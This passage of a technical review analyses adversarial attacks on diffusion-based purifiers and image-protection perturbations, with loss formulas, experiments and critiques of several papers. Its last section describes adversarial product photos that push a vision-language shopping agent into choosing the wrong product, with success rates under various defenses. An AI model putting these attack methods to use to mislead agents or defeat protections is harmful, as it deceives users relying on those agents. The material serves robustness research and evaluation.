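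At any given noise level, maximizing the denoising error is the same as maximizing the distance between the attacked image and its one-step reconstruction. This loss is similar to the deviated-reconstruction loss but takes less compute. Both have the same weakness, because maximizing either one favors perturbations that the denoiser removes.

If the network recovers the clean image perfectly, its noise prediction is wrong by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;\delta$, because the prediction includes the perturbation as noise. For a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, the squared error per value is 0.03 at step 100 of the usual schedule and 2.07 at step 10. At low noise levels, a perfect purifier can therefore have a higher loss than a network that always predicts zero noise, which has a squared error of 1 per value.

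### Latent models break and pixel-space models mostly don't

Xue and Chen tested the loss on three latent models and three pixel-space ones, which denoise the image itself. They edited clean and attacked images with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then denoises it. DiffPure does the same, though image editing often uses a text prompt and more noise. The test sets had 400 to 1,000 images.

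They scored the edits with four measures, two of which are in the table. FID compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a reference set, and LPIPS estimates how different an edited image looks from its original. For both, a large rise under attack means the perturbation ruined the edits.

| Model | Type | FID, clean | FID, 8/255 | FID, 16/255 | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, 16/255 |
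|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 178 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 179 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 186 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 110 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 188 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel | 85 | 82 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

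The pixel-space models' FID hardly changed, even at 16/255. Two of them had slightly higher LPIPS, but some of that increase may be perturbation left over in the output.

Xue and Chen attribute the latent diffusion model's vulnerability to its encoder. They cite earlier measurements in which a perturbation was up to ten times as large in the latent code as in the pixels. A pixel-space model has no encoder to amplify the perturbation, and its denoiser has trained on images with all levels of Gaussian noise.

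Their comparison of protection methods supports this explanation. Without protection, edited images had an FID of 166. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, AdvDM, which maximizes the denoising error, raised it to 297. PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder, raised it to 375, and Mist, which combines the two losses, raised it to 372. The encoder attack therefore did more damage than the denoising attack, and adding the denoising loss to it did not help.

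The same comparison includes versions that minimize the denoising error, which by the identity above should favor images that the denoiser returns unchanged. Xue and Chen describe the minimizing version of SDS as more effective than the maximizing one, but by their FID scores the maximizing version was more effective (299, against 231 for minimizing). The AdvDM scores were similar, at 297 for maximizing and 221 for minimizing.

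Used as a purifier, the pixel-space diffusion model DeepFloyd IF lowered the FID of AdvDM-protected images from 297 to 161, about the level of unprotected images. A latent diffusion model used the same way left it at 300. However, AdvDM had not targeted DeepFloyd IF, so this test resembles evaluating DiffPure against an attack on the classifier alone.

Xue and Chen report that an end-to-end attack on the pixel-space models also failed, and they illustrate the failure with example images. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, reports the same for adaptive attacks designed for pixel-space models. These results are consistent with the low robust accuracies that Kassis and colleagues measured for DiffPure. An attacker can change a classifier's label without visibly distorting the image, so a model that resists visible distortion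 may still pass on enough perturbation to fool the classifier.

### Attacking features inside the denoiser

*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim that pixel-space models are robust. Its attack, AtkPDM, targets the middle of the denoiser instead of its output. Most denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink the image through a series of blocks, process it at low resolution in a middle block, and expand it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half.

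AtkPDM adds noise to the clean and the attacked image at the same noise level, runs both through the frozen network, and maximizes the distance between their features in the middle block. It treats each set of features as a Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for the clean image and $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ for the attacked one. The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving one distribution onto the other:

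$$\mathcal W_2^2=\lVert\mu-\mu_a\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\Sigma_a-2\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma_a\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

After each step that raises this distance, a second step pulls the image back if its features in another network, VGG16, have moved too far from the original's. A variant called AtkPDM+ perturbs the image's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decodes the result, which makes the changes look more natural. The attack runs 300 steps per image, which take about five minutes on a V100 graphics card.

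The reference point improves on the denoising error. If the early blocks filter out a perturbation, the features with and without it match and the attacker gains nothing, whereas the same perturbation would still increase the denoising error.

Shih and colleagues tested three pixel-space models, trained on churches, cats and celebrity faces, with 30 images for each. AtkPDM corrupted edits more than using PGD to maximize the denoising error, even though the PGD images looked considerably worse before editing. Images made against the church model were almost as effective against a model trained on bedrooms. Neither cropping nor JPEG compression at quality 25 weakened the attack.

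Two differences limit how far this result applies to purifiers. AtkPDM has a perceptual limit instead of a per-pixel cap, so its perturbations aren't directly comparable with those of Xue and Chen. The edits also start from step 500 of 1,000, where only about 8% of the image's variance remains, compared with 90% in DiffPure, so the model has to regenerate much of the image and has more room for error. When Shih and colleagues attacked one fixed noise level at a time, steps 400 to 500 worked best, well beyond the noise level DiffPure usually uses on CIFAR-10.

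In a summary of their work, Shih and colleagues say that pixel-space models resist pixel-level attacks but are vulnerable to perceptual-level ones. This fits the linear model from earlier, in which purification removes fine-grained changes but not smooth ones.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (*Anti-Inpainting*, 2025) extend the feature attack to every block of the U-Net in a latent model that fills in masked parts of a picture. They push the attacked image's features away from the average features of the clean image. If a random draw already puts the features far away, they discard it and draw again. The attack therefore concentrates on the draws that still resist it, unlike DiffHammer, which concentrates on those that are easiest to fool. This makes sense because someone misusing a protected picture can try many random seeds and keep the best result. At 16/255, they report more distortion than six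 earlier methods on three image-similarity measures. Their model has an encoder, though, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable the denoiser is by itself.

### AntiPure's two opposite objectives

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who collects protected photographs of a person, purifies them, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the results to generate new pictures of that person. Ideally, the protective perturbation would maximize the fine-tuned model's error after purification, but this requires differentiating through the whole purifier. Yang and colleagues found that tracking a 2-gigabyte purifier's loss after only five denoising steps took up to 25 gigabytes of memory.

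They instead consider two simpler objectives for the purifier $P$, with perturbation budget $\eta$:

$$\delta_{\min}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\lVert P(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

$$\delta_{\max}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\lVert P(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

An attack can make the purifier leave the attacked image alone, so an ordinary protective perturbation can pass through and disrupt the fine-tuning. It can also make the purifier's output differ as much as possible from its input. The fine-tuning then works normally but learns from a damaged picture.

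Yang and colleagues chose the second objective for two reasons. The first has to be optimized together with the fine-tuning loss, which makes a good solution hard to find. They also think a purifier's output is too random at fine scales for an attacker to steer precisely. To illustrate this, they purified a clean image and an attacked version 100 times each, at two diffusion lengths, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The spread of the outputs was much larger than the distance between the two inputs, and the clean and attacked groups were closer together at the longer diffusion length.

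The plot is weak evidence against the first objective, because the attacked image was made by maximizing the denoising error. It shows that this attack barely shifts the distribution of purified images, but an attack that minimized the gap might shift it more. The second objective doesn't require a damaged output. A purifier that restored the clean image exactly would still leave a gap of up to $\eta$, the full perturbation budget, between its output and the attacked image.

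### Why the training loss does so little

Yang and colleagues found that maximizing the denoising error, a natural way to pursue the second objective, could not distort an image's structure, and they give three reasons.

One explanation is that a pixel-space purifier has no weak component like the encoder. In one experiment, researchers bypassed Stable Diffusion's encoder and attacked the latent codes directly, with a budget of 16/255 per code value. After fine-tuning on these codes, the model generated pictures that differed little from the decoded codes. The test put the attacker at a disadvantage, since a pixel attack of the same nominal size can move the code much further by going through the encoder.

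Another experiment maximized the denoising error on 200 images and compared clean and attacked features block by block. The features hardly differed in the shrinking half of the U-Net or in its middle block, which is the block AtkPDM targets. They diverged partway through the expanding half and became similar again at the output, perhaps because the skip connections brought in cleaner detail.

The second reason is that the purifier's weights never change. Fine-tuning on attacked images can teach a model the wrong thing and amplify a small perturbation, but a purifier keeps what it learned from clean images.

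A diffusion model forms an image's large structures at high noise levels and fills in fine texture at low ones. A purifier starts denoising at a fairly low level, where the structure is already in place. An attack that maximizes the denoiser's error at higher levels therefore targets steps the purifier never runs, while one that targets lower levels can change mostly texture.

### Adding texture and confusing the time steps

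AntiPure keeps the denoising error and adds two terms. The first, patch-wise frequency guidance, works on the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$. It cuts the estimate into patches of $s\times s$ pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then averages the coefficients in the finest quarter:

$$L_{\text{fre}}=\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{patches}}\,\frac{4}{s^2}\sum_{m,n=s/2}^{s-1}\mathrm{DCT}(\hat x_0)_{m,n}\Big)$$

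The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the coefficients keep their signs, the loss pushes every patch toward the same fixed texture, and Yang and colleagues observe a uniform grid pattern. This term avoids the main defect of the denoising error because it measures the texture in the predicted clean image, so a perturbation that the denoiser removes doesn't raise it.

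The second term, erroneous timestep guidance, uses the fact that the denoiser receives the time step as an input. The attacker tells the network that an image noised to level $t$ is at a much higher level $t_{\text{err}}$, set to 999 in the main experiments, and tries to make the two predictions agree:

$$L_{\text{err}}=-\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{\text{err}})-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

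If the predictions barely depend on the time step, the network can't adapt its denoising to the actual noise level. The attack maximizes the combination

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[L_{\text{den}}+0.5\,e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}L_{\text{fre}}+0.5\,e^{L_{\text{err}}}\big]$$

with $t$ drawn only from the steps that the purifier runs. Yang and colleagues include the factor $e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}$ to give the frequency loss more weight at low noise levels. In practice it does little, since it varies by only about 10% over the first 100 steps.

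### What survived forty rounds of purification

Yang and colleagues used photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. Their budget was 16/255 on a −1-to-1 scale, which equals the usual 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. They purified the images with GrIDPure, which processes overlapping sections of an image many times with a short diffusion length, here 40 iterations of 10 steps. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth, a method for teaching it a new subject from a few pictures, and generated 30 images per person.

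The table gives FID and identity similarity, which measures how closely the generated faces match the real person. Higher FID and lower similarity mean stronger protection. Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier method that attacks the fine-tuning process, had the highest FID of the four main baselines on both datasets.

| Attack | FID, CelebA-HQ | Similarity, CelebA-HQ | FID, VGGFace2 | Similarity, VGGFace2 |
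|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 78.84 | 0.6422 | 90.29 | 0.5938 |
| Denoising error only | 69.06 | 0.6293 | 76.32 | 0.5958 |
| With frequency loss | 65.69 | 0.6253 | 74.90 | 0.5644 |
| With time-step loss | 74.42 | 0.6489 | 76.75 | 0.5901 |
| AntiPure (all three) | 81.15 | 0.6112 | 90.77 | 0.5475 |

AntiPure did best on both measures. On VGGFace2, the frequency loss accounted for most of the drop in similarity. The time-step loss had little effect alone, but adding it to the frequency loss raised FID by about 16 points on both datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that the time-step loss makes the frequency loss more effective by changing which frequencies appear in the predicted noise.

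Maximizing the plain denoising error worked better than the AntiPure paper's discussion suggests. On CelebA-HQ it lowered similarity more than any of the four main baselines did, and it accounted for most of AntiPure's advantage over them on that measure. Targeting the purifier seems to have helped even with a poor objective.

Some of the damage may come from the purifier. Without perturbation or purification, FID on CelebA-HQ was 37.43 and similarity was 0.6935. Even SimAC, the weakest baseline, reached an FID of 67.37 after purification. A comparison with purified clean images would show how much of that rise comes from purification alone. Similarity is better evidence for AntiPure because it fell only to 0.6734 under SimAC.

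The number of purification iterations also matters. In a separate test on CelebA-HQ, increasing it from 10 to 40 raised similarity from 0.6020 to 0.6391 for Anti-DreamBooth and lowered it from 0.6362 to 0.5994 for AntiPure. Repeated purification removed the older Anti-DreamBooth perturbation, while AntiPure's effect grew.

Yang and colleagues present AntiPure as a diagnostic tool, and its effects are modest. The generated faces usually remain recognizable but have speckles or patches of odd texture. With LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute, Mist scored slightly better than AntiPure on one image-quality measure on CelebA-HQ. The attacker also has to know the purifier. One test switched to another version of Stable Diffusion, but only for the model that learned from the purified images, and the purifier stayed the same.

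### When do later steps correct the error?

The denoising error measures the network's response to states that the purifier may never reach. To compute the loss at step 10, the attacker adds that step's level of noise directly to the attacked image, so the state contains the whole perturbation. A purifier that starts at step 100 reaches step 10 only after 90 denoising steps. In the linear model, 90% of a perturbation then remains in a direction where clean images have variance 1, 10% where the variance is 0.01, and 2.5% where it is 0.001. The network might therefore make a large error on the state the attacker constructs but almost none on the state it receives during purification.

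*DIA* (2025) reports a similar weakness in image editing. AdvDM and PhotoGuard are much less effective against editors that first compute the noise that would generate the picture. This may be partly because these editors pass through different states from the ones AdvDM optimizes for.

GrIDPure's short diffusion length removes much of this mismatch in the first iteration, because the network starts from a state close to the attacked image. The linear model still predicts that repeated purification will erase a fine texture. In the direction with variance 0.01, one iteration would leave 84% of a perturbation and 40 would leave about 0.1%. This calculation ignores the part of an earlier image that GrIDPure mixes back in to preserve detail. AntiPure's effect instead grew over the iterations. The real network may have reinforced the texture each time, although damage to the image from the purifier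 itself could also contribute.

Errors would reinforce each other only if they pointed the same way from step to step. Maximizing the denoising error doesn't encourage this, because it measures only the size of each error. An error that brightens an area at one step can cancel one that darkens it at the next. The frequency loss favors the same texture at every noise level, so the errors may add up. AtkPDM's smoother changes can last for a different reason, which is that later steps are unlikely to remove a pattern that looks natural. In a latent model, the encoder can turn a small pixel change into a large change in the latent code before denoising starts.

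A large reconstruction error can also help the defender. In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues measured how accurately Stable Diffusion reconstructs an image after running the deterministic diffusion process forward and back. The average error was 0.004 for clean images, 0.034 for images attacked through the denoiser and 0.669 for images attacked through the encoder. Their purifier adjusts the image's code until the error falls to the clean level. A model fine-tuned on purified Anti-DreamBooth images had an identity similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.63 for clean images. An attacker who knows about this defense would have to keep the reconstruction error low, whereas maximizing the denoising loss raises it.

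Including the denoiser in the optimization doesn't guarantee that the perturbation will survive denoising. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes attempts to build a denoiser into two protection methods. The same denoiser still removed the resulting perturbations easily.

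## Does a successful attack fool the purifier or the classifier?

A wrong label after purification doesn't reveal which part of the defense failed. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat, and the classifier calls the purified picture a dog. This can come about in three ways:

- Redrawing: the purifier turned the cat into a dog, and a person looking at the purified picture would also say "dog".
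- Survival: the purified picture still shows a cat, but enough of the perturbation came through to fool the classifier.
- Drift: the label would have changed without any attack, because the purifier altered the clean picture too.

If attacks work by making the purifier redraw the image, a loss aimed at the purifier makes sense, and a better classifier can't repair the damage. If they instead rely on perturbations that survive purification, a more robust classifier might resist them. Evaluators shouldn't attribute drift to the attack.

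Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call drift "purification error". They illustrate it with data that cluster around 1 and −1. After noise is added to a sample from the cluster at 1, the reverse process carries it to −1. They point out that the convergence theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class.

Measuring drift requires only clean images. *TARO* lists 94.78% clean accuracy for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and, in two comparisons, 89.02% and 91.41% with DiffPure in front of it. Purification alone lowers accuracy by about three to six points. Kassis and colleagues measured 92.19% with a majority vote over 128 purifications, so voting may undo some of the drift, though they used a different sample of images.

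### A test with people and other classifiers

Someone has to look at the purified pictures to tell whether the purifier redrew the image or the attack survived purification. An evaluator could purify each clean image and its attacked version with the same noise draws, then ask people who haven't seen the originals to assign each result to one of the dataset's classes. The evaluator could also run the results through several separately trained classifiers that the attacker didn't use.

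| What happened | Label of the purified clean image | People's answer for the purified attacked image | Other classifiers' answer for the purified attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | Correct | Wrong class | Mostly the same wrong class |
| Survival | Correct | Original class | Mostly the original class |
| Drift | Wrong | Either | Either |

Other classifiers can't replace human judges, because perturbations often transfer between classifiers. In Kang and colleagues' transfer test, images made to attack one classifier behind DiffPure left two others at 37% and 40% accuracy. Either redrawing or a transferable perturbation would produce figures like these. It would help to know whether the classifiers agreed on the same wrong class, and how well similar perturbations transfer without a purifier.

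A classifier trained on adversarial examples would be a better judge if the attacker hadn't targeted it, because small leftover perturbations affect it less. Kassis and colleagues attacked such a classifier behind DiffPure and reduced its accuracy to 0.78%. That result measures the strength of their attack, but we can't tell from it what the purified pictures look like.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the human check on images before purification. Two annotators labeled 200 perturbed and 100 clean product photos, and they were at least as accurate on the perturbed ones. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so even visible changes hadn't altered what the photos showed. A complete test would also need labels for the purified photos. Kassis and colleagues also show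 their attacked images next to the originals, but their main claim is about the purifier's output.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues argue that an ordinary end-to-end attack targets the score network rather than the classifier. They say the attack turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial samples, and they offer Theorem 3.1 as proof.

Write $M^y(u)$ for the probability that the classifier gives an image $u$ its true label $y$. The attacker lowers this probability by following its gradient, averaged over $N$ purifications. The theorem gives the score network a set of parameters $\theta^t_x$ for each time step $t$, where the subscript marks a dependence on the input $x$. It then states that the attack optimizes the entire reverse process, adjusting these parameters toward

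$$\max_{\{\theta^t_x\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat x(0)}\big[1-M^y(\hat x(0))\big]$$

where $\hat x(0)$ is the purified image. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the attacker's objective as an average over every path $\tau$ that the purifier can take from the noised image to the purified one:

$$Q(x)=\int \big(1-M^y(\hat x(0))\big)\,p(\tau\,|\,x)\,d\tau$$

2. Differentiate with respect to $x$. Each path ends in a fixed image, so the classifier's output for that path is a constant, and only the path's probability changes:

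$$\nabla_x Q=\int \big(1-M^y(\hat x(0))\big)\,\nabla_x p(\tau\,|\,x)\,d\tau$$

3. Describe each path by its noise draws $\omega$ instead. Their distribution doesn't depend on $x$, so the derivative moves onto the output:

$$\nabla_x Q=-\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x M^y(P(x;\omega))\big]$$

4. Estimate this average from $N$ purifications, as EOT does.

The derivation is sound if the functions are smooth. The conclusion about the purifier is less secure, because which component looks like the target depends on how one writes the formula. Kassis and colleagues base their conclusion on step 2, where the classifier appears only as a constant and the attack seems to work by changing the purifier's output distribution alone. But step 3 gives the same gradient, and there the classifier's derivative appears, multiplied by the purifier's Jacobian.

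The notation $\theta^t_x$ adds to the problem, because the network's weights are the same for every image and never change during an attack. Writing them this way only restates that the network's outputs depend on its inputs, and it makes the attacker look stronger than they are. Someone who could choose the weights could make the purifier output any picture, but the attacker can choose only $x$, within the perturbation budget.

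Two extreme purifiers, both the author's own examples, show how little the theorem restricts. The first only adds Gaussian noise to the image, without any network. All four steps of the proof still work, but redrawing is impossible because the output is always the attacked image plus noise. The second ignores its input and returns a random picture from a fixed collection. The four steps work here too, but the path probabilities don't depend on $x$, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no influence. The theorem describes where the gradient flows but doesn't quantify how far a perturbation of 8/255 can move the output.

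The theorem does support a narrower argument against adding a separate purifier loss. An exact gradient of the classifier's loss already includes the input's effect on every intermediate state, so the extra loss doesn't capture any effect that the classifier's loss misses. The theorem doesn't cover attackers with only a few random draws, for whom an extra loss could still help.

### Can a small perturbation make the purifier draw another class?

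A formula that Kassis and colleagues quote from earlier work gives a rough answer for a perfect score network. Let $y=x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ be the noised image, scaled back up to the size of the original. The probability that the purifier returns an image $u$ is then

$$\Pr(u\,|\,y)\;\propto\;p(u)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\bar\alpha\,\lVert u-y\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\Big)$$

where $p(u)$ is the density of natural images. (They write the formula with the input image in place of $y$, but strictly it applies to the noised one.) The purifier prefers images that are natural and close to what it received.

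Suppose the only possible pictures are a cat and a dog, which are equally likely and a distance $D$ apart. The purifier then favors whichever is closer to $y$, so the attacker has to push the cat more than halfway to the dog. For CIFAR-10 on the −1-to-1 scale, the full 8/255 perturbation has length 3.48, which is enough only if $D$ is below about 7. The two pictures would then differ by about 16/255 per pixel value and would be hard for a person to tell apart. (This calculation is the author's own.)

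The purifier's own noise adds little at the usual diffusion length. After 100 steps, its standard deviation along the line between the two pictures is 0.34. If $D$ is 20, the perturbed cat is 6.5, or 19 standard deviations, short of the midpoint. After 500 steps, the standard deviation is 3.4, and the purifier would return the dog for about 0.2% of clean cats and 3% of attacked ones. More noise makes both drift and redrawing more likely.

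A real purifier should be easier to push than the two-picture model predicts, because the data contain far more than two pictures, some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, and a trained score network makes errors that the formula leaves out. Drift already changes the labels of clean images more often than the model predicts. Still, the calculation supports Yang and colleagues' argument that a purifier starting at a low noise level keeps the picture's large structures. An attacker would have to exploit errors in the network to make the purifier redraw a clear picture.

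Redrawing is more plausible with purifiers that use a classifier's prediction to steer the denoising toward one class. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the prediction comes from an image that may already carry an attack. If the attack has misled the guiding classifier, the guidance pulls the image toward the wrong class.

### The low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues' most successful attack seems at first to contradict the argument about large structures, because it uses smooth changes and almost always succeeds. They adapted it from UnMarker, an earlier attack by two of them that removes watermarks from images.

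The attack passes the image through a chain of learned filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. The attacker optimizes separate weights for each pixel. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, which would damage the whole picture. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Another factor reduces the influence of neighbors with very different colors, which protects edges. The attacker also adds a direct change $\delta$ to the image before filtering, so the filters spread it over nearby pixels. On CIFAR-10 the chain has four filters, from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels.

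With $x_a$ as the filtered image, the attacker minimizes

$$\ell\big(F(P(x_a)),y\big)+c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_a)-0.05,\;0\}$$

The first term is a margin loss. The second replaces the per-pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the original image. The penalty is zero while this distance is below 0.05. Above that, the constant $c$ ($10^8$ on CIFAR-10) makes it very large. The attack starts with filters that leave the image unchanged, and stops once the classifier mislabels most purified copies and the distance is within the limit.

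The table compares it with AutoAttack under majority vote. AutoAttack used the usual limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and both attacks had exact gradients.

| Purifier, dataset and classifier | Votes | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 128 | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 128 | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 8 | 29.69% | 0.00% |
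| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 8 | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 8 | 32.83% | 0.39% |

In all ten combinations that Kassis and colleagues tested, majority-vote accuracy was between 0% and 3.13%, so at most 8 of 256 images kept their correct label.

The low-frequency attack's loss depends only on the classifier's scores and the perceptual limit, so comparing it with AutoAttack can't show what an attacker gains by targeting the purifier. The two attacks also differ in their optimizers and, more importantly, in their budgets, since the low-frequency attack has no cap on the change to a single pixel value. Running the same filters with an additional cap of 8/255 on that change would show how much of the gain over AutoAttack comes from smoothness and how much from the larger budget.

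StAdv, another attack without a per-pixel cap, shifts pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their colors. Kassis and colleagues found that it also defeated every defense under majority vote, but it severely and visibly damaged ImageNet pictures, which suggests that the budget matters a lot. They consider the low-frequency changes imperceptible based on the 0.05 threshold established in earlier work, and didn't run their own user study.

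The attack's success is compatible with the argument about large structures, and may even depend on it being true. A purifier that preserves smooth content preserves both the cat and a smooth perturbation added to it. In the linear example, 90% of such a perturbation passed through. Kassis and colleagues explain the attack in much the same way, writing that abrupt changes to individual pixels disappear in the purifier's noise while smooth ones resist it. This explanation implies that the perturbation survives purification, which fits poorly with their claim that the purifier generates the adversarial content. Survival seems the better explanation, though nobody can be sure without examining the purified pictures.

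### TARO under the same attack

The defense in *TARO*, a paper from May 2026, doesn't follow a single path from noise back to an image. It improves the image over many iterations. Each time, it adds noise at two levels and denoises both versions in one step. The version with more noise gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, and the other gives a fine estimate $u_f$. The defense then moves the image toward

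$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

When $\gamma$ is small, the method relies on the coarse estimate, which suppresses perturbations but may lose the object. The fine estimate, which it relies on when $\gamma$ is large, keeps the details but may also keep the attack. An experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows both effects.

| $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with EOT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
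| 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 8.7 points |
| 1.0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 5.5 points |
| 1.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 6.1 points |
| 3.0 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 35.7 points |

At $\gamma=0.5$, most of the errors come from drift. Clean accuracy is 12.5 points below the undefended classifier's, and the attack lowers it by another 8.7. At $\gamma=3$, drift is much smaller, but the attack lowers accuracy by 36 points. The attack used an approximate gradient, so the third column probably overstates robustness, but the approximation doesn't affect the clean figures.

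A DiffPure variant kept none of its accuracy against the low-frequency attack. A version of TARO that adds a model of typical perturbations, trained on adversarial examples, kept 90.10%. AAOpt, an earlier defense with the same kind of perturbation model, kept 85.41%. The test used 64 images in three trials and 20 random draws per gradient, compared with 128 draws in the original attack on CIFAR-10.

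The comparison omits plain TARO, the two-level version without the perturbation model, and there is reason to doubt that it would have done as well. In a stricter test on 128 images, AutoAttack differentiated through the full purification process. Plain TARO kept 71.09% accuracy, compared with 88.27% under PGD with the approximate gradient, while the version with the perturbation model kept 87.50%. *TARO* warns that attacks which leave out parts of such an optimization loop can greatly overstate robustness, so independent evaluators should repeat the low-frequency test with exact gradients.

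In a transfer experiment in the same paper, low-frequency adversarial images made against the DiffPure variant fooled it every time. The TARO version with the perturbation model, which uses the same diffusion model, classified 94.7% of them correctly. The attacked images therefore still contained enough of the original class for another purifier to recover it, so the attack had not already changed the picture's class before purification. The attack depended heavily on the particular purifier, but the experiment doesn't show whether DiffPure redrew the pictures or passed the perturbation on.

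### Purifiers in front of AI agents

Lin and colleagues tested purifiers with an AI agent that reads a web page and picks a product. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. Each 960×540-pixel page shows five products, and the attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The purifiers process the page in overlapping tiles at full resolution.

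In one experiment, the attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues tried eight perturbations per page, up to 64/255 in size, and scored each purifier on the worst one. Each purifier in the table uses a single fixed noise level, given as a fraction of the full noising process.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on 200 clean pages | Accuracy on 60 attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
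| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

At low noise levels, drift is almost zero, so the attack causes most of the failures. These attackers hadn't optimized against the purifier, so survival is a much more likely explanation than redrawing. At level 0.4, drift can explain nearly all the failures. The undefended agent was right on about 93% of clean pages, so losing 15.5 points to drift leaves 77.5%, slightly less than the accuracy under attack.

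Drift can also come from shrinking the input, a simpler cause than noise. Many purifiers shrink it to the 256×256 pixels that their diffusion model expects. On photographs with text to read, this made small text unreadable, and the agent's clean accuracy fell by 35.7 points. With a similar purifier at full resolution, it fell by 4.0 points.

The same study found that a smooth perturbation can largely survive purification and still fail to fool the agent. After purification with a four-step method called DC-4, a median of 91% of a low-frequency perturbation's energy remained in the photo, but the agent was still right on 87.5% of the attacked pages. Ordinary web processing had a similar effect. Low-frequency perturbations fooled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages, but on only 2 after Lin and colleagues halved the photo's resolution, compressed it as a JPEG and enlarged it again. Processing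 can apparently remove the part of a perturbation that misleads the model while leaving most of the perturbation intact. To keep that part, the attacker probably has to optimize through the processing step, as the low-frequency attack on DiffPure did.

An attacker who did optimize through the purifier was much more successful.

| Defense | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
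|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |

The attack used the cross-entropy of the agent's decision as its loss, with no loss term on the purifier's own states, and took exact gradients through every denoising step of the diffusion purifiers. This ordinary end-to-end attack lowered accuracy by 30 points on DC-4 and 34 points on the fixed-level purifier.

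Lin and colleagues treat the figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds on robustness, and their test of a stronger attack supports this. On 20 pages, they extended the attack from 60 to 180 iterations and added a restart, which lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. Both started far above their scores on all 60 pages, so the test seems to have used easier pages or fewer types of perturbation, and it may be weak evidence about the harder cases.

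These pages would also suit the full test with human annotators. If the purifier redraws the image, the wrong product's photo should, after purification, look like the product the agent was asked to find. Annotators could check this at a glance because the photos are 176 pixels wide, far larger than CIFAR-10 images.
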